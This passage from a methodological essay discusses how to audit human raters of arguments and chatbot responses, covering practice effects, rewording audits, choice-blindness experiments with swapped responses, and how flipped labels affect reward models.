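Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026), in *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, ran the first half of this design. Each of 25 annotators looked for 20 techniques of social influence, such as flattery, in 30 dialogues. They then labelled about 174 other dialogues over two weeks, and finally relabelled the original 30. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does. They used a version that gives partial credit when sets of labels overlap.

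| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between annotators | 0.319 | 0.327 |
| Average time per dialogue | 6.56 minutes | 5.86 minutes |
| Certainty (1 to 5) | 3.67 | 3.92 |
| Reported workload | 50.8 | 60.6 |

As annotators gained practice, they became faster and more confident, but their agreement with each other barely changed. Their agreement with their own earlier labels was 0.442. They assigned almost the same number of labels in both rounds (1,821 and 1,816), but on average only 65% of the first-round labels for a technique reappeared in the second.

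The study had no comparison group that only waited, so it can't show how much of this change came from practice. The annotators also attended a question-and-answer session about the task after the first round, so instruction is another possible cause.

Markiewicz and colleagues infer that the later labels are of higher quality because AI models trained on them got better results. For a model trained on 30 examples, overlap with the annotators' labels on other dialogues rose from 0.521 to 0.536. But those other labels came from the same annotators, after the same question session. The gain shows that the final labels were closer to the middle ones than the first labels were, which could mean that the annotators' judgment had improved or that they had settled into a habit.

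An Estonian project seems at first to show a much larger improvement. In Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts (2025), *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset*, three annotators scored 1,000 texts from 0 (objective) to 100 (subjective). Four months later, two of them scored 250 of the texts again, and the correlation between their new scores was 0.678. The paper gives inconsistent figures for the first-round correlation on these texts, but none is above 0.24.

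Most of that rise may come from how the researchers chose the texts. They picked 220 of the 250 because one annotator's score was more than 50 points from the average of the other two. This selects texts on which someone slipped or reacted unusually, as well as texts that people really see differently. The slips mostly won't recur, so agreement will rise even if the annotators have learned nothing. Across all 1,000 texts, the same two annotators had a first-round correlation of 0.627, which isn't far below their second-round figure.

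Each annotator's new scores correlated better with the other's new scores than with their own old ones (self-correlations of 0.579 and 0.419). The two may have converged on a shared standard, but the selection would also lower the self-correlations, because it favours texts with odd first scores. One annotator thought a run of subjective texts had made the next ones seem more objective, so the unusual mix in the second batch may also have affected the scores. Repeating a random sample of texts would have avoided the selection problem.

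### States an auditor can reasonably assign

Position in the queue is the easiest state to vary, since software can shuffle the items without adding work for the rater. The mammography trial could do this with real patients because both reading orders counted as standard practice and the directors of the screening centres gave consent. Time limits are nearly as easy to vary, and they can apply to some raters and not others, like the 15-second delay in the trolley experiments. But a hurried rater may skip half of a long response. If the verdict then flips, that shows the effect of hurrying, not that the unhurried verdict was arbitrary.

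Practice is harmless but takes a lot of time. Each annotator spent roughly 17 hours on the middle phase of the social influence study, at about six minutes per dialogue.

Making raters seriously tired is harder to justify. Keeping people awake to see whether they misjudge chatbot answers would be wrong, but an auditor can test raters before and after work they would do anyway, as the radiology studies did. Raters must be free to stop. If the most exhausted leave, the results will understate the harm tiredness does, so the auditor should report how many left each group and compare the groups as assigned.

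### Why logs are a weaker substitute

Rating platforms already record the time of day, the length of each session and how long each verdict took. None of these is a state the auditor assigned. Quick raters may choose long sessions, and difficult items may be more common at the end of the day. A slow response could come from a tired rater, a hard question or a phone call.

Taylor-Phillips and Stinton report that readers in the mammography trial were about 7% more likely to recall women whose images they read in the evening. The pattern remained after the researchers excluded readers who never worked evenings, so differences in who was on duty don't fully explain it. Perhaps the readers were tired by evening, or the batches left until then were different.

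Before the trial, three years of routine logs from eight centres had suggested that opposite reading orders would find one extra cancer per 2,000 women. The trial assigned reading orders at random and found no such gain. Logs are still useful for deciding which states to test and for checking that raters kept to their assigned order and time limit. If the auditor shuffles every rater's queue from the start, each item's position in the log is also randomly assigned, although raters still choose when they work.

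## Rewording an argument while keeping its content

In most of the audits described so far, the rater judges the same words each time, while the auditor varies the position, the order, the day or the rater's state. In a rewording audit, the words change, and the auditor has to show that the claims and evidence stayed the same. If a warmer version of an argument wins more often, raters may have responded to the warmth, or the new version may make a stronger case.

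### From a list of claims to a set of verdicts

The auditor begins by listing the argument's claims and the evidence for each. Suppose an argument for lower speed limits contains the sentence "After the town lowered its limit to 20 mph, serious injuries fell from 40 a year to 28." The list should include the new limit, both figures and the order of events, but not the claim that the lower limit caused the fall, because the author didn't make that claim.

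Next, a person or a language model rewrites the argument. A warmer version might be "The lower limit now saves twelve people a year from a life-changing injury." This version leaves out the starting figure and adds the claim that the limit caused the fall in injuries, so any effect on the verdict could come from that claim rather than the warmer wording. A clumsier version keeps everything on the list: "Thankfully, the heartbreaking toll of serious injuries fell from 40 a year to 28 after the town lowered its limit to 20 mph."

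Other people then compare the two versions against the list. They shouldn't also give verdicts, because the comparison shows them what the auditor changed. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) tracked authors' claims through AI rewrites of paragraphs from computer science papers. They labelled claims as kept, strengthened, weakened, limited to the tested settings, retracted or dropped, and these labels suit this check well. An auditor also needs a label for claims that appear only in the new version. If any claim gets a label other than "kept", the auditor should repair the rewrite or discard it.

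A language model can do a first check of whether a rewrite changes the argument, but people should make the decision. In one set of 58 claims, the model that Liao and colleagues used for tracking marked 46 as retracted. Two doctoral students who read the full papers both saw a retraction in only 18 cases, and at least one did in 28. False alarms like these would only make an auditor discard some usable rewrites. Missed changes would do more harm, because altered arguments would then reach the raters.

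### Who sees which version

If the same rater judges both versions, the auditor can count how often the verdict changes and compare that with how often it changes when the same wording is repeated. But a rater who recognises the argument may repeat the old verdict, and may follow the second version more easily after reading the first. Showing the versions side by side is worse, because tone is then the only visible difference and raters end up judging whether tone should matter. Chen and Eger (2025), in *Do Emotions Really Affect Argument Convincingness?*, avoided this by having raters judge each version against a different argument for the same position.

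The alternative is to show each rater only one version of each item. Half the raters read the plain version of items 1 to 10 and the warm version of items 11 to 20, and the other half read the reverse. Suppose each rating is the sum of the rater's leniency, the item's quality, the effect v of the warm wording, and random error. Every rater and every item contributes equally to both versions, so leniency and quality cancel:

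average rating of warm versions − average rating of plain versions = v + leftover random error

This comparison doesn't need exact repeats, because random slips don't push the average in either direction. But, like the trolley experiments, it can't show how many raters would have changed their verdicts. Balanced assignment is therefore better for estimating how much wording shifts a dataset as a whole, while showing both versions to the same rater is better for estimating how many individual labels depend on the wording.

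Liao and colleagues ran a small balanced study of this kind. Four senior doctoral students each read 20 paragraphs, ten in each of two versions. Two students read each version of a paragraph and nobody read both, which gave 80 readings. GPT-6-astra, an OpenAI model, wrote both versions. In one it only polished the authors' text, and in the other it also tried to address the concerns a peer reviewer might raise.

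| Rating | Polished only | Revised for reviewers | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ease of reading (1 to 7) | 5.75 | 5.05 | −0.70 (−0.95 to −0.45) |
| Effort to understand (1 to 7) | 2.55 | 3.60 | +1.05 (0.75 to 1.35) |
| How certain the authors seem (1 to 5) | 4.35 | 3.38 | −0.97 (−1.20 to −0.75) |

Liao and colleagues point out that the intervals reflect variation between paragraphs, not between readers. Four readers who were each equally likely to lean either way would all lean the same way one time in eight, so the study can't establish how readers in general would respond.

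The comparison also tests more than wording. According to the tracking model, the revision for reviewers softened 33% of the authors' claims and retracted 9.5%, compared with 9% and 0.2% for polishing, so readers who thought the authors less certain were probably right. Readers also answered every comprehension question correctly for both versions, which shows that they were paying attention but means the questions couldn't detect a difference in understanding.

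### Turning emotion up and down

Chen and Eger wanted to know whether an argument becomes more convincing when it stirs stronger emotions. They collected 250 pairs of arguments in English and German. In each pair, both arguments took the same side on the same question, but one was more emotional. They then had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, write a calmer version of the emotional argument and a more emotional version of the other. This gave four pairs to judge for each item:

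| Pair | Emotional argument | Unemotional argument |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original | Original |
| 2 | Calmer version | Original |
| 3 | Original | More emotional version |
| 4 | Calmer version | More emotional version |

Five annotators, a mix of students and crowdworkers, judged each batch of 20 pairs, which contained the four pairs for each of five items. For each pair, they chose the argument they found more convincing or called the two equal, and compared how much emotion the arguments stirred in them. The researchers excluded the 38% of crowdworkers who failed at least two of three attention checks. Annotation cost about 1,500 euros.

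For each annotator, Chen and Eger compared the verdicts on pairs 2, 3 and 4 with the verdict on pair 1. The verdict stayed the same in roughly 54% to 62% of cases, depending on the source of the arguments. In speeches from the British and German parliaments, changes in favour of the more emotional wording outnumbered changes against it by an average of 8 percentage points. On an online debate portal, changes in each direction were about equally common, at 18% each. In a set of German arguments about statements such as "sharks can get cancer", 30% of verdicts moved against the more emotional wording and 14% moved towards it. The researchers suggest that such topics call for factual evidence, so emotion helps less or even hurts.

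The annotators' comparisons of emotion show that the rewrites didn't always work as intended. On a scale from −1 to 1, the German arguments meant to be emotional barely changed when GPT-4o toned them down, going from −0.38 to −0.46. Making the unemotional arguments more emotional worked much better, raising their score from 0.08 to 0.76. Verdict changes on pair 2 are therefore weak evidence about the effect of emotion in the German dataset, and separate results for pairs 2 and 3 would help.

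### What exact repeats would have added

Chen and Eger report no exact repeats, so we can't tell how many of the other 38% to 46% of verdicts changed because of emotional tone and how many would have changed if annotators had simply seen pair 1 again. With three possible answers, a rater who gives a favourite answer 74% of the time and each of the others 13% of the time will change 42% of verdicts on identical material. The annotators' actual rate may have been lower, since they judged all four pairs in one batch and could remember their earlier answers.

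All five annotators gave the same answer on convincingness for about 10% of pairs, and at least three did so for 78%. Five people choosing among three answers at random would reach a majority 63% of the time. These agreement rates don't show whether the annotators disagreed because their tastes differed or because each was inconsistent. Showing pair 1 a second time in every batch would have distinguished these explanations, but it would have required a quarter more verdicts.

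The repeat would also have reduced the study's dependence on a single verdict. Pair 1 is the reference for the other three pairs, so an annotator's mistake on it can look like three effects of tone. In Pair 4, both arguments change at once, so a flip can't be traced to either.

The direction of the changes is better evidence than their number. If tone had no effect and annotators were equally inconsistent on every pair, random changes towards and away from emotion would balance on average, even with ties, so chance alone is unlikely to explain a split of 30% to 14%. But an emotional argument that loses the original comparison can only improve or keep losing. Suppose it wins 30% of comparisons in pair 1, and a rewrite merely makes annotators less sure, so that it wins 40% in pair 2. Ignoring ties, the tally will show 10 points more movement against emotion than towards it. Some of the difference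 between datasets could come from which argument was ahead at the start.

Another possible cause is that GPT-4o wrote every altered version, while people wrote the originals. If annotators liked the model's cleaner prose, they would favour the calmer versions in pair 2, which would count against emotion, and the more emotional versions in pair 3, which would count for it. An auditor can remove this problem by having the model also rewrite the original without changing its tone, so that every version has been through the same process. The two versions in the study of defensive writing met this condition.

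### When the rewrite changes the meaning

The most serious threat to a rewording audit is a rewrite that changes what the argument claims. Chen and Eger checked 50 rewrites by asking three crowdworkers to rate how similar each one's content was to the original's. The average was 4.5 out of 5, where 5 meant identical content and 4 meant the same claims with minor differences. This is encouraging, but a few of the rewrites could still have been bad. The average would also have been 4.5 if 45 rewrites had scored 4.8 and the other five 1.8.

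The instructions to GPT-4o also left room for the content to change, because they required the rephrased text to keep the original's topic and stance but not every claim. If an automatic classifier detected too little change in tone, the software tried again up to five times, but no similar filter rejected rewrites that had lost content.

Both examples that Chen and Eger print in full lose some content in the rewording. The first, an argument that sharks can get cancer, illustrates emotion making a case less convincing. The original mentions that scientists have already found cancer in sharks, which is the most direct evidence possible. The emotional version calls sharks majestic and the disease cruel, but leaves out this finding. An annotator could prefer the original for that reason alone. The second example, a speech about British support for Ukrainian refugees, illustrates emotion helping.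 The calmer version omits the scale of a charity's donations by changing "millions in donations" to "financial contributions". Two examples can't show how common such losses are, but checking them against a claim list would have revealed both.

Some changes are harder to catch because they keep every listed claim but make the author's position seem different. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues studied this in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (2026). They had 1,501 British adults write paragraphs about political questions. AI models wrote alternative versions from the writers' numerical ratings, notes or finished paragraphs, and the writers edited those versions until they were satisfied. About 10,000 other people then rated the paragraphs and their writers without knowing that AI was involved.

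Readers' ratings moved by an average of 4.8 points out of 100 across 20 scales when a model only rewrote a finished paragraph, and by 6.0 when it was told to "improve" the paragraph. Some scales measure qualities that rewording may legitimately change, such as clarity or friendliness. Others measure how extreme or open to persuasion the writer seems, which is closer to content. Across all types of input, AI assistance made writers seem 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident. Röttger and colleagues also cite evidence that models alter meaning even when asked only to correct grammar.

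The writer's approval isn't a sufficient check. Writers left 77% of the AI paragraphs unedited, although most disliked the idea of AI making their politics look more extreme. Telling the model to preserve the writer's stance may not be enough either. In a follow-up where models wrote from notes, this instruction reduced the exaggeration from 7.4 to 6.2 points, which was not statistically significant.

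In another follow-up that also used paragraphs written from notes, Röttger and colleagues found that the AI paragraph changed readers' opinions by 2.9 points more than the writer's own where readers had formed very different impressions of the two. Where the impressions were similar, they found no significant difference in persuasiveness. A well-worded argument may therefore persuade partly because it seems to come from someone with a firmer position or more knowledge. But the measure of impressions also included clarity, so the result doesn't separate the effect of changing the message from the effect of putting the same message better.

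Moderate positions seem to be the hardest to preserve. In *Stance Drift*, Liu, Bien and colleagues (2026) had each of nine language models write arguments from given stances on 112 debate topics, then identify the stance of its own arguments. With default instructions, no model recovered the original stance more than 70% of the time. GPT-5.4 recovered "agree strongly" 99.6% of the time but "agree" only 14.7% of the time. The models were writing new arguments, not rewording existing ones. Some of the errors came from the reading step, which is another reason not to rely on a model to check whether a rewording has kept the content.

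An auditor should therefore check content in two ways. Some people compare both versions with the claim list. Others read only one version and state what position the author holds and how firmly, on a scale from 0 to 100. If the average answers differ between versions, the rewrite has changed the apparent position, even if every item on the list is still there. The auditor can then choose a closer rewrite from several candidates. Röttger and colleagues did this automatically, using a model trained on earlier readers' ratings, and cut the exaggeration from 7.4 to 3.4 points.

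### Several rewrites of the same argument

With only one rewrite per argument, the auditor can't separate the effect of a warmer tone from the effect of some other change in the wording. Suppose 60% of raters prefer an argument to its rival in the original wording, and four warm versions get 59%, 61%, 58% and 41%. The last version probably has a fault that the content check missed. If all four got about 50%, their shared tone would be a much better explanation. Extra rewrites don't require more verdicts, because each rater still needs to see only one version, but each version then gets fewer verdicts.

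Kunievsky and Pertusi (2026), in *Content vs. Form*, used several rewrites to study why American school students from richer families get higher essay scores. GPT-4o rewrote each of about 20,000 essays at six levels of writing quality, with instructions to preserve the arguments. They assumed that content and style contribute separately to a score:

score of version k of essay i = content of essay i + style effect of level k + random error

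If this is right, averaging over the six levels adds the same amount of style to every essay, so any remaining difference between essays comes from content. The gap between richer and poorer students was 0.67 points on a six-point scale. Kunievsky and Pertusi attribute 69% of it to content, 26% to style and 5% to differences in how the two groups' essays were marked.

However, no person marked the rewrites. The researchers fitted a statistical model to the human scores of the original essays and used it to predict scores for the rewrites. In the originals, good arguments and polished writing usually go together. Measures of style accounted for about 98% of the variation in scores that measures of content could explain. The model therefore had little basis for learning how people would mark a strong argument in clumsy prose, which many of the rewrites contain. The percentages may be right,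 but they aren't evidence about how human raters respond to rewording.

The method also depends on the rewrites preserving content. GPT-4o checked its own rewrites and rejected 0.2% to 4% of them, depending on the level. In the example Kunievsky and Pertusi print, a student mentions the view that teachers should design summer projects so that students can learn. In the highest-level version, the teachers' projects would "provide a structured opportunity" for learning, which is a slightly better reason than the student gave. Content's share of the gap also depended on the type of rewrite, rising to 76% when the researchers replaced the six levels with a plain request to rewrite the essay.

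A human audit can use the same design with people giving the scores. The rewrites should come from different sources, preferably including at least one human writer, because different AI models can skew a text in the same way. The three that Röttger and colleagues tested all shifted readers' impressions in the same direction on 18 of 20 scales, and averaging over their rewrites would not remove that shift.

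### Edits that should change the verdict

A rater whose verdicts stay the same after every rewording may be judging the content carefully or not reading at all. The auditor can distinguish the two with control edits, which change the content but keep the tone and length the same. In the speed-limit argument, the auditor could change the second injury figure from 28 to 39. A fall from 40 to 39 would barely support the conclusion, so attentive raters should prefer the argument less often.

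The control edits that Dev and colleagues use to test AI judges keep a response's topic and structure, and people can accept, correct or reject each edit before the judge sees it. In records of AI agents at work, reviewers had to correct 14 of the 16 edits meant to make the agent's performance worse. An audit of human raters should have similar checks, because a control edit that leaves the argument as strong as before will make careful raters look careless.

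Small edits are easier to interpret than large ones. Liao and colleagues had a model delete only the unsupported qualifications from revised paragraphs, and in 143 of 144 cases the shortened text contained no new words. AI reviewers scored the shortened paragraphs lower, by an average of 0.82 points out of 10. But the score fell further when the deletions were longer, so part of the drop may reflect lost content or reduced length. Replacing one figure with another avoids that problem.

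With both kinds of edit in the same audit, four combinations are possible:

| Rewording moves verdicts | Control edit moves verdicts | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Raters are judging the content |
| Yes | Yes | Raters respond to both content and wording |
| Yes | No | Raters are following the wording and missing the evidence |
| No | No | Raters aren't reading, or the rival argument is much too strong or too weak |

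The last possibility is why the rival should be a close match. If an argument wins 97% of its comparisons, better wording can hardly raise its win rate, and a moderate loss of evidence may not make it lose. The auditor can also compare the effects of wording with those of control edits. If changing 28 to 39 lowers the argument's win rate by 24 percentage points and a colder tone lowers it by 8, the tone matters about a third as much to these raters as the argument's main piece of evidence.

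### Is tone ever irrelevant?

Even a perfect rewrite can't show whether raters are wrong to respond to tone. Chen and Eger note that researchers in their field often treat appeals to emotion as a fallacy, while a tradition going back to Aristotle counts emotion as part of persuasion, alongside reasoning and the speaker's character. They don't consider an emotional appeal a fallacy in itself, but they acknowledge that their study doesn't separate justified emotions from unjustified ones, and the dispute largely depends on that distinction.

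In one of their examples, a member of the British parliament argues for a law against stealing pets, on the grounds that current law treats a stolen dog like a stolen phone and ignores the owner's distress. That distress is part of the harm the law is supposed to prevent. Removing it to make the argument sound neutral would remove a reason for the law, and describing it in flat language might understate how bad it is. Distress has no bearing, however, on whether sharks can get cancer. If raters reward emotion in the argument about pets and penalise it in one about sharks, as the parliamentary and factual datasets loosely suggest, they may be judging well.

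Making an argument sound more confident or more cautious can also change its content, because tone indicates how strong the evidence is. Liao and colleagues asked two doctoral students to compare 60 added qualifications with the full papers. Both students considered 36 of them redundant, meaning that a careful reader would learn nothing new from them, and 16 warranted. An auditor who treated all hedging as a matter of style would have removed the 16 warranted qualifications too.

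Whether raters are wrong to be swayed by wording depends on the question they were asked. Chen and Eger asked annotators which argument they personally found more convincing, so someone who chooses an argument because its vivid description moved them is answering truthfully. The same choice would be a mistake if the question were which argument gives better evidence. Raters should consider style in a school writing test, where the marking scheme explicitly rewards skilful language.

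Before collecting any verdicts, an auditor should therefore write down why the planned change is irrelevant to the question on the raters' screen. This is easy for a change such as "do not" to "don't", but hard for a change in emotion or confidence. Reporting the two kinds of rewording separately lets a reader who thinks emotion can be a reason still use the results for contractions and synonyms.

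## What raters can report about their own verdicts

Raters can only guess whether order or wording swayed their verdicts. A rater who picked the left-hand answer about a mortgage, for example, has seen it only on the left and doesn't know what they would have picked with the sides reversed. An audit finds out by showing them the reversed pair. Asking raters whether they were swayed, or having them confirm each recorded choice, would take much less work than collecting every verdict twice, but neither would show whether the verdict changes when the sides are reversed.

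### Identical stockings

In the 1970s, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson posed as market researchers and asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, but nobody gave its position as a reason. When the interviewers asked directly whether position could have affected their choice, nearly everyone said no.

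Some of them were probably correct, since about a quarter would have picked the right-most pair even if position had no effect. The result was so lopsided that others must have been wrong, but the experiment can't identify which ones because each person chose only once.

People also say they were influenced by things that had no effect on them. Nisbett and Wilson gave students a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a baby drowns, and cut a description of the baby's messy crib from some copies. The cut had no detectable effect on the emotional impact students reported, yet 86% of those who read the description said it had added to the impact. An auditor relying on answers like these would miss real effects and look for ones that don't exist. Nisbett and Wilson said they had mostly picked situations where they expected people to be wrong, so their results don't show how often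 people misreport in general.

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that the stocking experiment is weaker evidence against introspection than psychologists have assumed. On this view, the shoppers may have known how they were deciding and been unaware only of what caused them to choose as they did. Even if this is right, it doesn't help an auditor, who wants to know the cause.

### Reasons that raters can report

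People report an influence on their choices much more accurately when they regard it as a reason. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025), participants made 100 choices between homes to rent, described by nine attributes such as size and nearby traffic. They then reported how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers compared these reports with weights estimated from the choices. The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 in a study of films. About half the participants in the home studies had used a single attribute, which is easy to report, but the averages without them were still 0.75 and 0.82. Other people who saw all of a participant's choices, and were paid for accuracy, estimated the weights less accurately than the participant did.

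The screen listed every attribute by name, and Morris and colleagues did not test position or wording. Their result suggests that raters can tell an auditor whether they put accuracy above friendliness, which an invariance audit can't measure. Asking raters what they were looking for might also identify anyone who always reads "helpful" as "informative".

Evidence is mixed on whether people can tell when something irrelevant has influenced their judgment. *Influencing Pain Inferences Using Random Numerical Anchoring* reports that a random number shifted judgments of pain only among participants who said it had influenced them. Two earlier studies by Wilson and colleagues had found such shifts even among people who denied any influence. However, participants in the newer study whose answers landed near the number could have inferred the influence from that closeness. Dividing people by their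 reports would then put most of the apparent effect in one group, even if everyone was equally susceptible. Philosophers who reported stable opinions showed order effects just as large as other philosophers did.

### Swapped photographs

Asking raters to confirm their choices seems easier, because they only need to remember what they picked. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) tested something close to this in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*. They showed 120 participants 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

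Participants noticed 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time, and at most 26% when swaps they identified in an interview afterwards are included. Swaps between dissimilar faces were no easier to notice than swaps between similar ones. Participants explained swapped photographs with as much detail, emotion and confidence as their real choices, and some cited features that only the rejected face had. Johansson and colleagues called the effect choice blindness. Of the participants who noticed nothing, 84% said they would have noticed such a swap.

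But nobody asked participants to check the photograph. Johansson and colleagues were sure that most people would have spotted the swaps immediately if asked to check. So a platform that asks "Is this the response you chose?" should catch more errors than one that only asks for a reason.

### Swapped chatbot responses

Wu applied the method to AI preference labels. Fifty people recruited through Prolific, a website for finding research participants, each compared 20 pairs of chatbot responses. After some choices, Wu showed the participant one response on a new page, labeled it as the one they had selected, and asked them to justify the choice. For four pairs per person, Wu showed the rejected response instead.

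Participants objected in 18 of the 200 swapped trials, or 9%. All 18 objections came from 11 people. Language models, with some human checking, sorted the written justifications:

| Justification | Trials | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Says that this is not the chosen response | 18 | 9% |
| Describes the response the participant had chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Describes the rejected response on the page | 42 | 21% |
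| Too vague to match to either | 71 | 35.5% |

One participant chose a response that mentioned the planet Venus in explaining why Lucifer is called the morning star. The page then displayed the other response instead, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet and the brightest object after the moon and sun. The participant seems to have accepted the substitute completely, praising it as specific and accurate and repeating the claim about brightness.

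Justifications that described the original choice were more common, and Wu treats them as a sign of implicit memory. A simpler explanation is that these participants remembered their choice well and didn't reread the page before typing. Vague justifications, such as "Good response. I like it", are no evidence either way.

Participants had little to help them notice a swap, because the page displayed one response without its A or B label and they couldn't see the two side by side. The text was unfamiliar, and they had no personal stake in it. Professional platforms often keep both responses on the screen and don't usually ask for a written reason, so their raters might notice more or fewer swaps. Fifty online workers are too few to give a precise rate for raters in general.

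### Failing to notice is not changing one's mind

Whether a rater reports a swap depends on memory, attention and willingness to complain, while the flip rate on exact repeats depends on whether the rater would make the same choice again. A rater who tosses a coin for every pair but remembers each result would notice every swap and still flip on half the repeats. Someone with firm preferences would never flip, but would miss every swap if they never read the justification page. Wu never showed participants the same pair twice, so the 91% of swaps that went unreported doesn't measure how many verdicts would have flipped.

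Many people also notice a swap and keep quiet. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, had 41 people choose between colour photographs and swapped eight choices per person. Participants reported 56% of the swaps during the task. After the researchers revealed the trick and asked which pictures it had affected, the total rose to 92%. Participants wrongly picked out only about 3% of the unswapped pictures, so they weren't just guessing. Their pupils also widened at swaps they hadn't reported at the time. Some had assumed they had pressed the wrong key, and others that the swaps were part of the experiment. With black-and-white faces, the total was 72%.

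Similarly, nine people in Wu's experiment raised no objection during the task but described the swaps in a questionnaire afterwards. Wu argues that this makes no difference to developers, because a rater who notices a swap and says nothing leaves the same bad label as one who doesn't notice. That is true if software has recorded the wrong choice. Ordinarily, though, the label comes from the rater's original click, and failing to object to a later page doesn't change it.

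Wu also reports that participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, and suggests that many labels may be unstable. But those labels came from other people, so lasting differences of taste could explain the disagreement equally well. Swaps can also create instability. Wu cites experiments in which people's later choices shifted towards faces they had wrongly been told they preferred. An auditor who uses swaps should therefore collect the other verdicts first.

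### How much flipping matters to a reward model

Wu's reward-model experiment suggests roughly when inconsistent verdicts become a practical problem. Reversing 16.3% of labels halved the smaller model's margin between preferred and rejected responses, while halving the larger model's margin took 32.6%. With 30% of labels reversed, the smaller model's accuracy fell by only 4.5 percentage points.

A smaller margin isn't necessarily a fault. Suppose raters prefer the better of two responses 90% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 2.2. If 16.3% of labels are reversed, that response wins only 0.9 × 0.837 + 0.1 × 0.163, or 77%, of the labels, and the gap falls to 1.2. A perfectly fitted model would lose nearly half its margin on this pair and still rank the responses correctly. More worryingly, when the smaller model was trained with 10% of labels reversed, its preferences differed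 on 11% of test pairs from those it had when trained on the original labels.

To compare these figures with an audit, suppose raters go against their own favourite with the same probability e on every pair. Their repeat flip rate is then 2e(1 − e), so a flip rate of 32% means that 20% of labels go against the rater's favourite. Wu's reversals came on top of errors already in the dataset, which Wu puts at 10–15% of labels. Adding the two gives:

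| Labels Wu reversed | Total labels in error | Equivalent repeat flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10–15% | 18–26% |
| 16.3% | 23–26% | 35–39% |
| 32.6% | 36–38% | 46–47% |

The raters in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* changed at most 32% of their verdicts after three days. By the same reckoning, that makes them less consistent than Wu estimates the original dataset's annotators were, but not by enough to halve even the smaller model's margin. Wu bases this rough estimate on 63% agreement between researchers and annotators. If slips caused all the disagreement, the error rate would be nearly 25%.

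The effect of wrong labels depends on which labels are wrong as much as on how many. When Wu reversed the 30% of labels with the smallest margins, the smaller model changed its preference on 40% of test pairs. Reversing the 30% with the largest margins changed its preference on 23% of pairs, and reversing a random 30% changed it on 20%. Reversing a random half of all labels, which leaves no information in them, changed it on 44%.

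Wu's experiment is a harsher test than indecisive raters would provide, because it reversed all the labels on close pairs, while raters who toss a coin on those pairs reverse about half. It more closely resembles a bias that consistently turns close verdicts the wrong way, as a taste for confident wording might. A developer should therefore worry more about a modest wording effect concentrated on close pairs than about the same number of random flips, and an overall flip rate can't distinguish the two.

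### Reviewing earlier marks

Raters can do more than confirm a choice if they have something specific to correct. In *MQM Re-Annotation* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2025), 18 professional translators marked errors in machine translations and then reviewed a set of existing marks, which they could delete, change or add to. The existing marks came from the same translator, a colleague or a computer program, and the translators weren't told which.

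| Marks under review | Kept unchanged | New marks, as a share of existing ones |
|---|---|---|
| The translator's own | 81–83% | 30–41% |
| A colleague's | 62–67% | 55–59% |
| A program's | 48% | 174–202% |

Translators found many errors they had missed, even when reviewing their own work. To test whether reviewing improved the marks, Riley and colleagues compared sets of marks from people who had not worked on each other's, so copying could not produce agreement. They measured how often two sets agreed on which of two translations was better. For English–German, agreement was 57% between single passes and as high as 66% between reviewed sets. For Chinese–English, it rose from 53% to as much as 57%. Some of this gain may come from spending longer on the text, but extra time can't explain the gain from reviewing a program's marks, because that took slightly less time than starting from nothing.

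Riley and colleagues also planted false error marks in one document per language pair. On average, translators left 13% of them unchanged in Chinese–English and 25% in English–German. Most translators left a smaller share than average, but one left 79%. Like control edits, the planted marks identify reviewers who accept whatever is in front of them.

Deference may be a bigger problem when there is no clear error to find. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 410 online workers label the themes of remarks from community conversations, some with suggestions from an AI model. Workers who saw suggestions were no faster, but they generally felt more confident, and their labels moved strongly towards the model's. Their confidence therefore did not show that they had judged independently. Using their labels as the answer key raised the model's measured performance.

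### When to ask

Raters should record their own verdict before they see anyone else's. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) describes a project in which annotators labelled what a text reveals about its speaker before seeing an AI model's labels. The model caught some things the annotators had missed, such as a remark that a dish didn't look vegetarian, which suggested that the speaker was vegetarian. For many categories, the human labels had missed about half the correct answers, but the researchers calculated this on cases chosen because people and the model disagreed, so the usual rate was probably lower.

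An auditor can follow the same order with preference verdicts. The rater chooses, and the platform saves the choice. After all the audit's showings are over, the rater sees some pairs again, along with the recorded choice, and can correct a slip or explain the reason for the choice. The auditor should keep both the original and corrected verdicts and calculate flips from the originals. A rater who can see their old answer can easily repeat it, so the finding that translators kept 81–83% of their own marks can't replace a repeat test with the earlier answer hidden.

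Raters' explanations are most useful for finding out why verdicts moved. If a pool of raters shows a position effect of 12 points, some may mention that they stop reading once the first answer seems good enough. The auditor can test that by requiring them to open both answers. Raters who say that order made no difference should still be included in the calculation.

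## How many verdicts an audit needs and what it costs

Suppose 20% of verdicts flip when items return unchanged and 30% flip when the auditor has reworded them. With 50 items in each group, that is 10 flips against 15, and chance alone could easily produce such a gap. With 5,000 in each group, chance almost certainly couldn't produce the same 10-point gap. An auditor therefore chooses the smallest effect worth finding and collects enough verdicts to have, by convention, an 80% chance of finding it (the power of the test). The test is conventionally allowed a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no effect (its significance level).

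The standard error is the typical amount by which an estimate differs from the true value by chance. A result is significant at the 5% level if it lies more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true effect were exactly that large, about half of all audits would fail to reach significance. For 80% of audits to reach it (80% power), the true effect has to be 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in total. For 90% power it has to be 3.24 standard errors, which raises every required sample size by about a third.

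### Excess flips

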